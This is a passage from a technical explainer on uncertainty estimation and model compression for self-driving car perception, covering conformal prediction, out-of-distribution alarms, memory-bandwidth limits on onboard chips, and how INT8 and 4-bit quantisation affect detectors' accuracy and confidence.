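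The last row shows their own method, which also considers how closely an object's features resemble those of training objects. It barely helped with corruption but helped more when corrections fitted in Boston were tested in Singapore, lowering the ECE from 5.1% to 3.6%. Estimating this resemblance took 9 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, about four times as long as Karjol and Hanna's whole detector needed per image on a desktop GPU. A simpler version took 0.6 milliseconds but gave the camera detector almost no improvement under corruption.

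A single scaling factor is the least demanding correction for an embedded computer to run. Kassem Sbeyti, Karg and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty*, consider it better suited to embedded use than isotonic regression, though it can correct less because it changes every uncertainty by the same proportion.

### Conformal prediction step by step

None of these corrections comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction offers one by reporting a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the usual version. With 999 held-out objects and a 10% error target, it works as follows:

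1. Run the network on the held-out objects and give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the network assigned to its true class. A high score means a bad prediction.
2. Sort the 999 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the score at position (999 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 900 as the threshold.
4. For each new object, report every class that would give a score no higher than the threshold.

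Suppose the 900th smallest score is 0.85. The set then contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15. If the network gives a new object 0.60 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "pole", the car has to allow for a pedestrian or a cyclist.

If the new object is drawn in the same way as the other 999, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900, in which case the set contains the true class. This guarantee holds for any network, but a poor one will produce sets too large to be of much use.

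The method also works for distances. The score is then the error divided by the predicted standard deviation *σ*, and

*interval = predicted distance ± threshold × σ*

If the threshold is 2.1 and the network predicts 20 m with a *σ* of 1 m, the interval runs from 17.9 to 22.1 m.

The 90% is an average over many possible held-out sets. Angelopoulos and Bates show that the actual figure is typically between 88% and 92% with one set of about 1,000 cases.

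### When the guarantee fails

The counting argument requires exchangeability, which *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines as a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. Video frames do not meet this condition. At ten images a second, 999 successive frames cover only 100 seconds of driving, and the same pedestrian may appear in 50 of them. The threshold therefore depends on a few people and may not be right for the next street. Drawing the frames from many separate drives reduces this problem.

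New weather also breaks the assumption. If all the held-out images show clear days, a foggy image will tend to score high instead of being equally likely to take any place in the ranking. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) acknowledges that changes in weather, lighting or sensors can violate the assumption for driving detectors. The car's own behaviour can violate it too. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* explains that a new control policy may change the distribution of future scores, so a car that brakes earlier because of its prediction sets may need a new threshold.

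A shift can also make the sets too cautious. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) set limits for trajectory prediction using slow traffic in nuScenes, aiming for 90% coverage, and they covered 99.8% of fast traffic. The paper concludes that coverage holds when speed changes, but the fast traffic was easier to predict. The paper didn't test limits set using fast traffic on slow traffic, where coverage would probably be too low.

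Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee is only an average over all cases. If pedestrians at night make up 2% of the objects, the sets could miss the right answer for every one of them and still reach 90% coverage overall if they contain the right answer for 91.8% of the other objects. Engineers can calculate a separate threshold for this group, but they need enough examples. With 99 examples, the group's actual coverage would typically vary between about 84% and 96%.

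### A limit on missed objects

The prediction sets above exist only for objects that the detector found. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, instead apply a related method, conformal risk control, to the detector's confidence threshold. They choose the highest threshold that satisfies

*(n × average share of objects missed + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ permitted share*

where *n* is the number of held-out images. With 99 images and a permitted share of 20%, the average share missed on those images can be at most 19.2%.

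Taylor and colleagues tested this with the largest YOLOv8 detector on BDD100K. With a threshold set on clear-day images, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects at night, well over the 20% limit. Separate thresholds for night images brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, far too many for a braking system. The detector had been trained on general photographs, so one trained on night driving would probably meet the limit with fewer false alarms.

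No threshold could bring misses close to zero, because the detector did not find 11% to 18% of the objects at any usable confidence. Separate thresholds also require the car to recognise the weather, and Taylor and colleagues' camera-based estimators could not reliably identify fog.

They also propose choosing the threshold by cost. Suppose an engineer would accept *λ* false alarms to avoid one miss. Keeping a box that has a probability *p* of being real costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and discarding it costs *λp*. Keeping it is therefore the better choice when

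*p ≥ 1 ÷ (1 + λ)*

For *λ* = 10, the detector should keep every box with a probability of at least 9.1%. This rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. In real fog, about 17% of the boxes near that threshold were correct, so the rule would discard some boxes worth keeping.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Huseljic and colleagues argue that a detector trained only on cars and pedestrians should recognise an unfamiliar scene, such as a flock of sheep, as a problem and leave the decision to the driver. This requires a score for how unfamiliar the input is, such as the disagreement among an ensemble's members or the distance from the training features, and a threshold above which the car reacts. Lowering the threshold catches more unfamiliar scenes but causes more false alarms.

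Even a low false-alarm rate can produce frequent false alarms. At ten images a second, a rate of 1% means one every ten seconds on average. Limiting them to an average of one an hour requires a rate of at most 1 in 36,000. An AUROC of 95% does not show whether a method can achieve this, because the AUROC averages over all possible thresholds and a car has to use a single threshold.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) measures the delay before the alarm and the average time between false alarms, which are closer to what a driver would notice. Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay. At ten frames a second, three frames take 0.3 seconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels 8 m.

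*TRIM* (2026) monitors the activations inside a lidar detector for signs that it is missing an object or is about to miss one. On nuScenes, monitoring a sequence of frames worked better than monitoring one frame at a time, perhaps because many failures develop gradually, for example when a parked van hides more and more of a pedestrian.

### What the car can do with the numbers

The mildest response is to slow down. Suppose fog halves the distance at which the detector is reliable, from 60 m to 30 m. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 60 m at speeds up to 54 mph, but within 30 m only at speeds up to 36 mph.

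The car can also widen its safety margins by planning for the worst value in an interval, treating the pedestrian at 17.9 to 22.1 m as 17.9 m away. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, tested a similar idea in simulated cruise control. Their program estimates which positions and speeds could have produced the network's output, then acts on the riskiest. It prevented safety violations in 33 of 45 previously unsafe scenarios and increased completion time by only 2.8% on average. Miao and colleagues suggest that it failed in the other 12 because the estimated range did not always include the true positions and speeds.

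Guo and colleagues suggest that a car should rely more on other sensors for braking when its detector is unsure. A common method weights each sensor's estimate by 1/*σ*². If a camera estimates 20 m with a *σ* of 3 m and a radar estimates 23 m with a *σ* of 1 m, the combined estimate is 22.7 m. If the camera wrongly reports a *σ* of 0.5 m, it outweighs the radar and the combined estimate drops to 20.6 m. Poor calibration can therefore distort the combined estimate even when each sensor's own estimate stays the same. In *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, Küppers (2023) found that correcting class and position uncertainty improved the tracking of objects over time.

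If the doubt persists, the car can ask the driver to take over, provided there is one with time to react. A driverless taxi has to stop instead, preferably away from traffic. These fallbacks are disruptive, and an unnecessary stop on a motorway is dangerous, so the threshold for triggering them has to be high.

With a high threshold, a small change in the scores has a large effect. Suppose the scores in familiar driving follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the fallback triggers when a score exceeds 4. Scores in unfamiliar scenes have the same spread but a mean of 5. The car processes ten images a second, and the table shows what happens if every score shifts by half a standard deviation.

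| Shift in all scores | False triggers per hour | Unfamiliar images that trigger the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 69% |
| None | 1.1 | 84% |
| +0.5 | 8.4 | 93% |

An upward shift in the scores makes false triggers about seven times as frequent, which passengers would soon notice. A downward shift cuts them to one in eight hours, so the car seems to work better, but it fails to react to 31% of unfamiliar images instead of 16%. Engineers have to measure these rates on long recordings, because real scores rarely follow a bell curve this far from the mean and triggers tend to come in bursts over successive frames. A new camera, a software update or rounding the network to INT8 could shift the scores.

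## Fitting the model into the car's computer

The car's computer has limited arithmetic speed, memory, power and cooling. Many networks would be too slow or too large for it without rounding to INT8 (8-bit integers), but this rounding can invalidate carefully chosen thresholds. The most important limit and the best way to shrink a network vary from one network to another.

### Arithmetic, memory, power and heat

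Manufacturers give a chip's arithmetic speed in TOPS (trillions of operations per second), usually for 8-bit integers. Waymo designed its own chips to process raw sensor data and run networks on it, and these chips alone deliver over 1,000 TOPS. They share the car's liquid cooling, which keeps the computer at full speed in the heat of Phoenix. The computer has two halves that normally work together, and if one fails, the other takes over. Any network the car needs after such a failure must therefore fit into one half.

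NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits* gives figures for two boards that other developers can buy. The current one, DRIVE AGX Thor, has 1,000 TOPS (trillion operations per second), 64 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 273 GB/s, which is the speed at which the chip can move data to and from memory. The previous board, DRIVE AGX Orin, has 254 TOPS and a bandwidth of 200 GB/s. Arithmetic speed roughly quadrupled between the two boards, while bandwidth grew by just over a third.

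NVIDIA lists the Thor kit's system power as 350 W. Over ten hours of driving, the kit would draw 3.5 kWh from an electric car's battery, and nearly all of it would turn into heat. The in-vehicle version works at up to 45 °C, but the inside of a car parked in the sun can get hotter. The much smaller board in *FALCON*, the camera system that maps occupied space, draws 8.7 W at its peak but has only 4 GB of memory.

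Limiting a board's power doesn't necessarily save energy. In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured greenhouse cucumbers with a camera and a Jetson Orin Nano, a small NVIDIA board. The board's 7 W mode drew 29% less power than its 15 W mode but took 2.4 times as long, so it used 73% more energy per cucumber. Most of the extra energy went to keeping the board switched on for longer. Excluding idle power, the increase was 16%, which is the better guide for a car whose computer is on anyway. The length measurements were equally accurate in both modes, because a power limit slows the chip without changing its arithmetic.

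### Why memory bandwidth is often the limit

Vision-language-action models process images and text together, write a short explanation of what the car should do, and then produce a trajectory. NVIDIA's Alpamayo models work this way. They write the explanation one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip has to run the language part of the model again for every token. The chip's fast internal memory is far too small for billions of weights, so it has to read them all from main memory each time. This sets a minimum:

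*time per token ≥ bytes of weights ÷ memory bandwidth*

The table applies this formula to a model with 10 billion parameters on DRIVE AGX Thor. It assumes an explanation of 16 tokens, which is about the average that *FlashDrive* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports for Alpamayo 1.5.

| Bits per weight | Size of weights | Minimum per token | Minimum for 16 tokens | Distance at 60 mph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
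| 16 | 20 GB | 73 ms | 1.17 s | 31 m |
| 8 | 10 GB | 37 ms | 0.59 s | 16 m |
| 4 | 5 GB | 18 ms | 0.29 s | 8 m |

Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per weight, a total of 20 billion operations, which take 0.02 ms at 1,000 TOPS. Reading the weights at 8 bits takes about 1,800 times as long, so a chip with twice the TOPS would be no faster at this task. Halving the bits per weight would halve the minimum time per token.

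Measured speeds come fairly close to this limit. NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* covers the Jetson AGX Thor, a related board for robots. TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available* reports that it has the same bandwidth, which would limit a 4-bit language model with 8 billion parameters to 68 tokens a second. In the benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B reached 51 to 55 tokens a second.

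When the board generated eight texts at once, its total output rose to 309 tokens a second, because it used each weight it read for all eight. A data centre with many users can take advantage of this, but a car usually has only one current scene to process. Waymo also says its computer often works on small batches.

Bandwidth matters less while the model is processing its input. A driving model takes in thousands of image and text tokens before it generates any output, and it can process them together, so each weight read from memory is used for all of them. With 3,000 tokens, a model with 10 billion parameters needs 60 trillion operations. That takes at least 60 ms at 1,000 TOPS, compared with 37 ms to read the weights at 8 bits. Storing the weights with fewer bits would not speed up this stage unless the chip also did the arithmetic with fewer bits.

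NVIDIA's benchmark includes two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one using AWQ and the other NVFP4. They generate text at similar speeds, but the AWQ version takes 216 ms to process a 383-token prompt, while the NVFP4 version takes 31 ms. AWQ stores only the weights in 4 bits and leaves the activations in 16 bits, whereas NVFP4 is a 4-bit floating-point format that the chip can calculate with directly.

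In an ordinary camera detector, arithmetic and moving activations usually take longer than reading the weights, because the detector applies each weight at many places in the image. Karjol and Hanna's small detector has 11.2 million parameters, which the Thor board could read in 0.04 ms at INT8.

The weights also have to fit into memory. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo2 Super* (2026) reports 32 billion parameters for the language part of the model and 2.3 billion for the part that produces the trajectory. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 69 GB, more than the Thor board's 64 GB. At 4 bits they would take up 17 GB, but generating each token would still take at least 59 ms.

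### Rounding numbers to integers

Quantisation replaces each number *x* with an integer *q*:

*q = clamp(round(x ÷ s), −128, 127)*

Here *s* is the scale, the size of one step. The clamp replaces anything above 127 with 127 and anything below −128 with −128. To recover an approximate value, the chip multiplies *q* by *s*. The simplest way to choose the scale is

*s = largest absolute value in the sample data ÷ 127*

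If the largest value in the sample is 6, *s* is 0.047. An activation of 1.00 becomes 21, which stands for 0.992. In the car, an activation of 7.5 would become 127, the same as an activation of 6, and so stand for 6.0. Rounding causes the first error, which is at most half of *s*. Clipping causes the second, which has no upper limit. A larger *s* reduces clipping but makes the rounding coarser.

The saving in arithmetic comes from moving the scales outside the sum. If *s_w* is the scale of the weights and *s_x* the scale of the inputs, then

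*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … ≈ s_w s_x × (integer products added together)*

The chip does all the multiplying and adding with integers and applies the scales once at the end.

A tensor is a block of numbers, such as all the weights in one layer. With one scale per tensor, a few large numbers determine the step size for all the others. Suppose the weights of one channel (the weights that produce one of the layer's outputs) go up to 10, while another's only go up to 0.1. A shared scale would be 0.079, and every weight in the second channel would become −1, 0 or 1. With one scale per channel, both would use the full range of integers.

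Weights can have a separate scale for each output channel because each output has its own sum, so the chip can apply the scale after adding. The input channels all go into the same sum, so if each had a different scale, the chip couldn't add the integer products directly. Activations therefore usually share one scale per tensor, and most of the failures described below start with activations.

The formula above is symmetric around zero, so half of the integers go unused when activations are never negative. An offset would avoid this, but NVIDIA's compiler, TensorRT, doesn't support one, as Fuengfusin, Yoneda and Suganuma (2026) point out in *Mixed Precision PointPillars for Efficient 3D Object Detection with TensorRT*.

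### A range set by a few extreme values

Range setting went badly wrong at first in *FALCON*. In the first layer that processes its bird's-eye map, the largest activation in the sample data was 206.6, but 99.9% of the activations were below 6.0. Setting the range by the largest value gives a step of 206.6 ÷ 127 = 1.63. This rounds values from 0 to 6 to only five integers, 0 to 4, and leaves the other 123 positive integers for the remaining 0.1% of activations.

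The remedy was to clip every activation at 32 before setting the scale. This reduced the step to 0.25, so 25 integers now covered the values from 0 to 6.

| | Range up to 206.6 | Clipped at 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Step size | 1.63 | 0.25 |
| Integers for values from 0 to 6 | 5 | 25 |
| An activation of 1.0 becomes | 1.63 | 1.01 |
| An activation of 206.6 becomes | 206.6 | 32 |

The actual steps differ slightly because FALCON's chip allows only powers of two, such as 0.25 or 2, which lets it rescale a number by shifting its bits.

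Clipping worked because the extreme values carried little information. When only the part of the network that processes the map used INT8, with clipping, the model kept 98% of its FP32 score. On night scenes, changing the clipping limit to anything between 16 and 64 moved the score by at most 0.7 points.

The complete INT8 system lost 7.2% of the FP32 score on average, but the loss was larger for people on the road. The pedestrian score fell from 16.8 to 12.9 out of 100, and the bicycle score fell from 11.5 to 5.5. The board labelled about half of the space occupied by bicycles as free. The FP32 scores were already poor, and *FALCON* acknowledges that the system detects far too few people for a braking function.

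Using more sample data can also make a quantised network much less accurate. Fuengfusin and colleagues quantised PointPillars, a detector that sorts lidar points into vertical columns and processes them like an image seen from above, and set the ranges from the largest values in the sample. The network's average score was 24 points higher with four lidar frames than with 4,096. A larger sample is more likely to contain an extreme value, which widens the range and makes every step coarser.

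Fuengfusin and colleagues therefore recommend using very few frames. This avoids outliers, but it is risky because the result depends on which four frames the engineer happens to draw. Engineers can get the same effect deliberately by clipping at a value chosen using a large, varied sample.

### Training with simulated rounding

Post-training quantisation (PTQ) sets the ranges and rounds the values in a finished network. Quantisation-aware training (QAT) trains the network further while simulating the rounding, so the weights can adapt. QAT requires the training data and much more computing time than PTQ.

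In each forward pass, QAT rounds weights and activations as the chip will. The difficulty comes when the program calculates how to change the weights. A tiny change in a weight almost never changes its rounded value, so the true gradient is zero nearly everywhere, and the weights would never move. The usual solution is the straight-through gradient, which treats rounding as if it had no effect:

*gradient for x = gradient for the rounded x, if x lies within the range, and 0 otherwise*

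Suppose the rounding step is 0.1 and a weight is 0.34, so the network uses 0.3. The gradient at 0.3 is −0.8, so a larger weight would lower the loss. With a learning rate of 0.01, the training program raises the stored weight to 0.348, but the network still uses 0.3. If the gradient stays the same, the next update raises the weight to 0.356, and the network switches to 0.4. The training program has to keep the unrounded weights so that these small changes can add up, but the car needs only the rounded weights, stored as integers.

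The straight-through gradient is mathematically wrong, but it usually points in a useful direction. The table shows Fuengfusin and colleagues' results for PointPillars on KITTI. Precision is average precision in percent for objects of moderate difficulty, and time is for one forward pass on a Jetson Orin. FP16 means 16-bit floating point.

| Version | Cars | Cyclists | Pedestrians | Average | Time |
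|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 78.5 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 64.6 | 32.9 ms |
| FP16 | 78.5 | 64.7 | 50.5 | 64.6 | 18.3 ms |
| INT8, PTQ | 37.0 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 13.1 | 14.8 ms |
| INT8, QAT | 72.3 | 56.8 | 45.6 | 58.2 | 14.8 ms |
| INT8 with one FP16 layer, PTQ | 74.7 | 61.5 | 47.9 | 61.4 | 14.3 ms |
| INT8 with three FP16 layers, PTQ | 77.5 | 63.8 | 50.2 | 63.8 | 18.4 ms |
| INT8 with three FP16 layers, QAT | 78.6 | 64.0 | 50.8 | 64.5 | 18.4 ms |

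After plain post-training quantization (PTQ), the detector still found some cars but almost no cyclists or pedestrians. Quantization-aware training (QAT) recovered most of the loss, but the average score was still 6.4 points below that of the 32-bit floating-point (FP32) model.

### Mixing precisions

Keeping just the first layer, which processes the raw lidar data, in FP16 helped more than retraining the whole network. That layer accounted for 48 of the 51.5 points lost to post-training quantisation (PTQ), and it ran no faster in INT8 than in FP16 on the Jetson Orin.

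Fuengfusin and colleagues found the sensitive layers by quantising one of the 23 layers at a time and measuring the score. They then kept the one, two or three most sensitive layers in FP16. This took far fewer trials than testing all 1,771 combinations of three layers.

The version with three FP16 layers is hard to justify on this board because it takes 18.4 ms, while the plain FP16 network takes 18.3 ms and is more accurate than the PTQ version. Fuengfusin and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra conversions between formats. On a desktop GPU, the same mixture was slightly faster than FP16, so an engineer who timed it only there, or chose the layers by accuracy alone, would miss the slowdown. FP16 also provides most of the speedup over FP32 by itself, so comparing INT8 only with FP32 overstates the benefit of quantisation.

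Other networks are sensitive to quantisation in different parts. In *FALCON*, the step that projects camera features onto the map needed 16-bit integers. With INT8 there, the network would have lost 9.4 of its 31.4 points. Anderson, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking*, worked with fixed indoor cameras. They got the best balance of speed and accuracy by quantising only the layers that extract image features. The attention layers, which set how much weight each piece of information gets, were consistently sensitive.

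### One scale for two kinds of number

Some networks put numbers with very different meanings into the same tensor. Kaur and colleagues used a detector whose last layers output box coordinates from 0 to 640 pixels together with confidences from 0 to 1. With one scale for all of them, 255 steps have to cover 640 pixels:

*s = 640 ÷ 255 = 2.51*

The maximum confidence of 1 is only 0.40 of a quantisation step, so every confidence score rounds to zero. As a result, the quantised detector returned no detections in any image, although it was the fastest version on the Raspberry Pi 4, a small general-purpose computer.

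Choosing a different range can't solve this. For 0.85 to round to 1 instead of 0, the step must be no larger than 1.7, and 255 such steps cover only 434 pixels. Kaur and colleagues instead left the last layers in FP32. Detection then took 1,406 ms, compared with 1,929 ms for the FP32 network and 793 ms for the useless INT8 one. The average error in cucumber length rose from 0.82 to 1.12 cm, but this could be chance, since there were only seven cucumbers.

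The same layout is common in newer detectors that don't need a separate step to remove duplicate boxes. Engineers could also put coordinates and confidences in separate tensors, or divide the coordinates by 640 first so that all values lie between 0 and 1. Coordinates would still have steps of 2.5 pixels, but the confidences would not be lost.

A similar conflict inside a network can be harder to notice than one that leaves a detector finding nothing. PETR, a family of detectors for cars with several cameras, adds information about each pixel's viewing direction to the image features. Yu, Shu and colleagues (2025) found in *FQ-PETR* that the direction values ranged from about −130 to 130, while the image features stayed between about −4 and 4. After quantisation, only three to five integers were left to represent the image features.

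Clipping would not help here, because the large values contain direction information that the detector needs. SmoothQuant and QuaRot, two general methods for handling extreme activations, did not help enough. SmoothQuant divides an activation by a constant and multiplies the matching weight by the same constant. This leaves their product unchanged and makes the activations easier to quantize but the weights harder. QuaRot rotates groups of values. For example, rotating the pair (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives (7.1, 7.1), which has a smaller maximum and so allows a finer quantization step.

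Yu and colleagues changed the network instead. They calculated the direction information from one point along each pixel's line of sight rather than many, and removed a function that had enlarged the values about 11-fold. This cut the range of the values to ±29.7. The table gives the average precision on nuScenes for two networks in this family.

| Network | FP32 | INT8 with SmoothQuant | INT8 with QuaRot |
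|---|---|---|---|
| PETR, original | 31.4 | 20.7 | 22.8 |
| PETR, redesigned | 31.5 | 31.3 | 31.5 |
| StreamPETR, original | 49.5 | 18.7 | 20.0 |
| StreamPETR, redesigned | 50.5 | 49.4 | 50.1 |

Part of the improvement comes from a change to softmax, the function that attention layers use to turn scores into shares. Softmax raises *e* to the power of each score, so small errors in the scores become large errors in the shares. If scores are rounded to values 5 apart, which is typical for PETR, rounding can change a score by 2.5 and multiply its exponential by about 12.

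Subtracting the largest score from all of them leaves the shares unchanged and makes every score zero or negative. Scores below −20 then contribute almost nothing, so the integers only need to cover −20 to 0. The step falls to 0.16, so rounding changes an exponential by at most 8%. When Yu and colleagues quantised only these scores in the original PETR, precision fell to 13.8 if they rounded before the subtraction and stayed at 31.4 if they rounded afterwards.

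The redesigned networks have to be trained again, so PTQ no longer avoids training, which is its main advantage. Yu and colleagues compared this with QAT on the original design, which reached 30.3 after 24 passes through the data and did not improve with 12 more. Their speed comparison is less convincing because it was run on a desktop GPU and did not include an FP16 version. The INT8 network processed 27.6 images a second and the FP32 network 7.1, but in the PointPillars tests, FP16 alone had provided most of the speedup.

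### Using fewer weights

Pruning removes weights that have little influence on the output. Engineers usually train the network further afterward to recover lost accuracy. Setting scattered weights to zero saves little time unless the chip can skip them, but removing whole channels reduces the work on any chip. If every layer loses half of its channels, each has half as many inputs and outputs, so the weights and the arithmetic shrink to about a quarter. Engineers have to check which objects the smaller network misses, because a channel that has little effect on average may matter for a rare object.

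Distillation produces a small network without cutting up a large one. Its loss typically combines the labels with the teacher's outputs:

*loss = (1 − λ) × error against the labels + λ × difference from the teacher's output*

where *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher's output counts.

### A small driving model or a faster large one

In November 2026, NVIDIA released Alpamayo 2 Edge, a compact driving model for use in the car. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) describes a language part with 2 billion parameters and a separate part that produces the trajectory. The model writes an explanation only when the situation calls for one, which saves time in routine driving. On DRIVE AGX Thor, it takes 160 to 190 ms to go from camera image to trajectory, according to the article's AI-generated summary. A car at 60 mph travels about 4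 to 5 m in that time.

The bandwidth formula shows why the model's small size matters. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 2 billion weights needs at least about 15 ms per token, so generating 16 tokens alone would take at least 234 ms. To write an explanation of that length in under 190 ms, the model has to use fewer bits per weight or produce several tokens each time it reads the weights. NVIDIA's software produces several tokens per read using DFlash2, in which a small draft model proposes tokens and the main model checks them.

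NVIDIA also trained the model in closed-loop simulation, which improved its driving score by 48.9%. That figure compares two versions of the small model, so it doesn't measure how much worse the small model drives than a large one.

FlashDrive, from August 2026, takes the opposite approach and speeds up a large model without replacing it. Li and colleagues started with Alpamayo 1.5, which has 8.2 billion parameters in its language part and 2.3 billion in its trajectory part, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5 10B* (2026). They changed five things:

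1. They combined many small GPU tasks into larger ones, which reduced the time lost in starting each task.
2. The model normally processes the last four frames from each camera, although it has already seen three of them. FlashDrive processes only the new frame and reuses stored results for the others. Li and colleagues retrained the trajectory part to work with these slightly outdated results.
3. A draft model proposes eight tokens at once, and the main model checks them in a single pass. It accepts 5.6 on average, so it reads its weights far less often.
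4. The trajectory part refines a path in eight steps. The middle steps change little, so FlashDrive reuses earlier calculations for four of the eight.
5. They quantised the language part to W4A8 (4-bit weights and 8-bit activations). The trajectory part stayed at 16 bits because its outputs are the most sensitive to rounding.

W4A8 addresses both limits described above. The 4-bit weights take less time to read for each token, and the 8-bit activations speed up the arithmetic on the long input. The table gives times in milliseconds on an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU. The trajectory error is the average distance between the predicted path and the car's actual path over the next 6.4 seconds.

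| | Original | Changes 1 to 4 | With W4A8 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing images | 87.0 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Reading the input | 165.3 | 58.9 | 47.2 |
| Writing the explanation | 271.7 | 57.5 | 45.3 |
| Producing the trajectory | 192.9 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| Total | 716.9 | 176.0 | 151.4 |
| Trajectory error | 1.71 m | 1.56 m | 1.57 m |

Quantisation accounts for only 25 of the 566 ms saved. It was applied last, when there was much less time left to save, so it would probably have helped the original model more. It also reduced the memory needed for six trajectories from 31.6 to about 18.3 GB. The last two columns isolate its effect on the trajectory error, a change of about 1 cm. With the best of six trajectories, the error even fell slightly, from 0.850 to 0.844 m. These errors come from recorded drives, not closed-loop simulation.

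The workstation result does not hold on a board small enough to fit in a car. On a Jetson Thor, FlashDrive cut the time from 3,770 to 944 ms, but a car at 60 mph still travels 25 m in 944 ms. Generating six trajectories took 1.5 seconds. Alpamayo 2 Edge, a smaller model, is about five times as fast on the related DRIVE board, so it is currently the more realistic choice for a car.

Li and colleagues also let both versions of the large model drive in a simulator, on 100 scenes.

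| | Original | FlashDrive |
|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Off-road rate | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Wrong-lane rate | 0.45 | 0.51 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the faster model drives no less safely. The evidence is weak, because with 100 scenes chance could easily explain a difference between 19 and 15 collisions. The original model also left the road too often to be a useful standard for safety. Nor can the comparison show the effect of quantisation, because FlashDrive includes all five changes and a retrained trajectory part. Rounding could have made the driving worse while the retraining made it better. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues would have to run FlashDrive on the same scenes before and after the change to W4A8.

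## What quantisation does to robustness and confidence

FlashDrive's W4A8 version scored almost the same as its 16-bit version on recorded drives. Most tests of quantised networks also compare average scores on ordinary data. These tests are weak evidence of how quantisation affects confidence or performance in fog and under attack, because rounding mainly changes answers where the network's top options already had similar scores.

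### Why rounding matters more in bad conditions

A classifier gives each class a raw score and picks the highest. The margin is the lead of the top class over the runner-up. Rounding inside the network shifts all the scores slightly, and Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, give a condition under which the answer cannot change:

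*largest shift in any score < margin ÷ 2*

The top class stays ahead even if its score falls by that much and the runner-up's score rises by the same amount. In the invented example below, rounding lowers the pedestrian score by 0.15 and raises the pole score by 0.10 in both images.

| | Clear image | Foggy image |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 scores for pedestrian and pole | 4.00 and 1.00 | 1.60 and 1.40 |
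| Margin | 3.00 | 0.20 |
| INT8 scores for pedestrian and pole | 3.85 and 1.10 | 1.45 and 1.50 |
| Probability of "pedestrian" | 95% → 94% | 55% → 49% |

Rounding error from quantisation can make a network mistake a pedestrian for a pole in fog, even if it classifies the same pedestrian correctly in clear conditions. Fog, noise and darkness remove the details that separate one class from another, so the gap between the top class scores shrinks and the same rounding error changes more answers. The error may also grow if a disturbance pushes activations outside the range that engineers set using clear images. Rounding can also push a detection below the confidence threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, a detector misses a person scored at 0.26 if rounding lowers the score by 0.02.

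Quantisation can change many answers with little effect on average accuracy, because some changes introduce errors and others correct them. If 300 of 10,000 answers go from right to wrong and 210 go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points, although 5.1% of the answers have changed.

Quantisation can also change a network's confidence without changing its answer. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a network that gives two options 51% and 49% before quantisation, and 95% and 5% afterwards. A car that slows down when its network's confidence is low would no longer slow down in this case. Temperature scaling can reduce such overconfidence on average, but it cannot correct a network that now classifies a pedestrian as a pole.

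### Four-bit weights and corrupted photographs

*Recti-Q* (Yaghoubi Araghi, Pilevar and Lin, 2026) rounded the weights of image classifiers to 4 bits and left the activations at higher precision. The accuracy of DeiT-small, a compact classifier built from attention layers, fell from 79.9% to 78.9% on clean ImageNet photographs, but from 39.5% to 33.8% under the most severe contrast change in ImageNet-C, a version of the dataset with simulated corruptions.

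The next table shows the effect of using fewer bits. The corrupted scores are averages over the severe contrast change and three kinds of severe noise.

| Bits per weight | Clean | Corrupted | Corrupted, with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 79.9% | 34.0% | – |
| 4 | 78.9% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 73.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Going from 4 bits to 3 lowers the score by 5 points on clean photographs and by 17 on corrupted ones. These four corruptions are among the worst cases, so the average drop over all corruptions is probably smaller.

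Quantisation also reduced DeiT-small's accuracy on an unfamiliar style of image. After training on photographs, paintings and cartoons, the model scored 96.4% on those styles both before and after quantisation, but its score on sketches fell from 68.6% to 64.6%.

The adapter in the table is a small addition to the last layer:

*corrected scores = quantised network's scores + correction computed from its features*

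Yaghoubi Araghi and colleagues trained this correction on 5% of the clean ImageNet training images and left the quantised network unchanged. The correction added 0.3 MB to a 26 MB network. It recovered 2.7 of the 5.6 points lost under the contrast change, but at most 0.4 of the about 4 points lost under the three kinds of noise. On the sketches, a correction computed from the final scores instead of the features recovered nothing.

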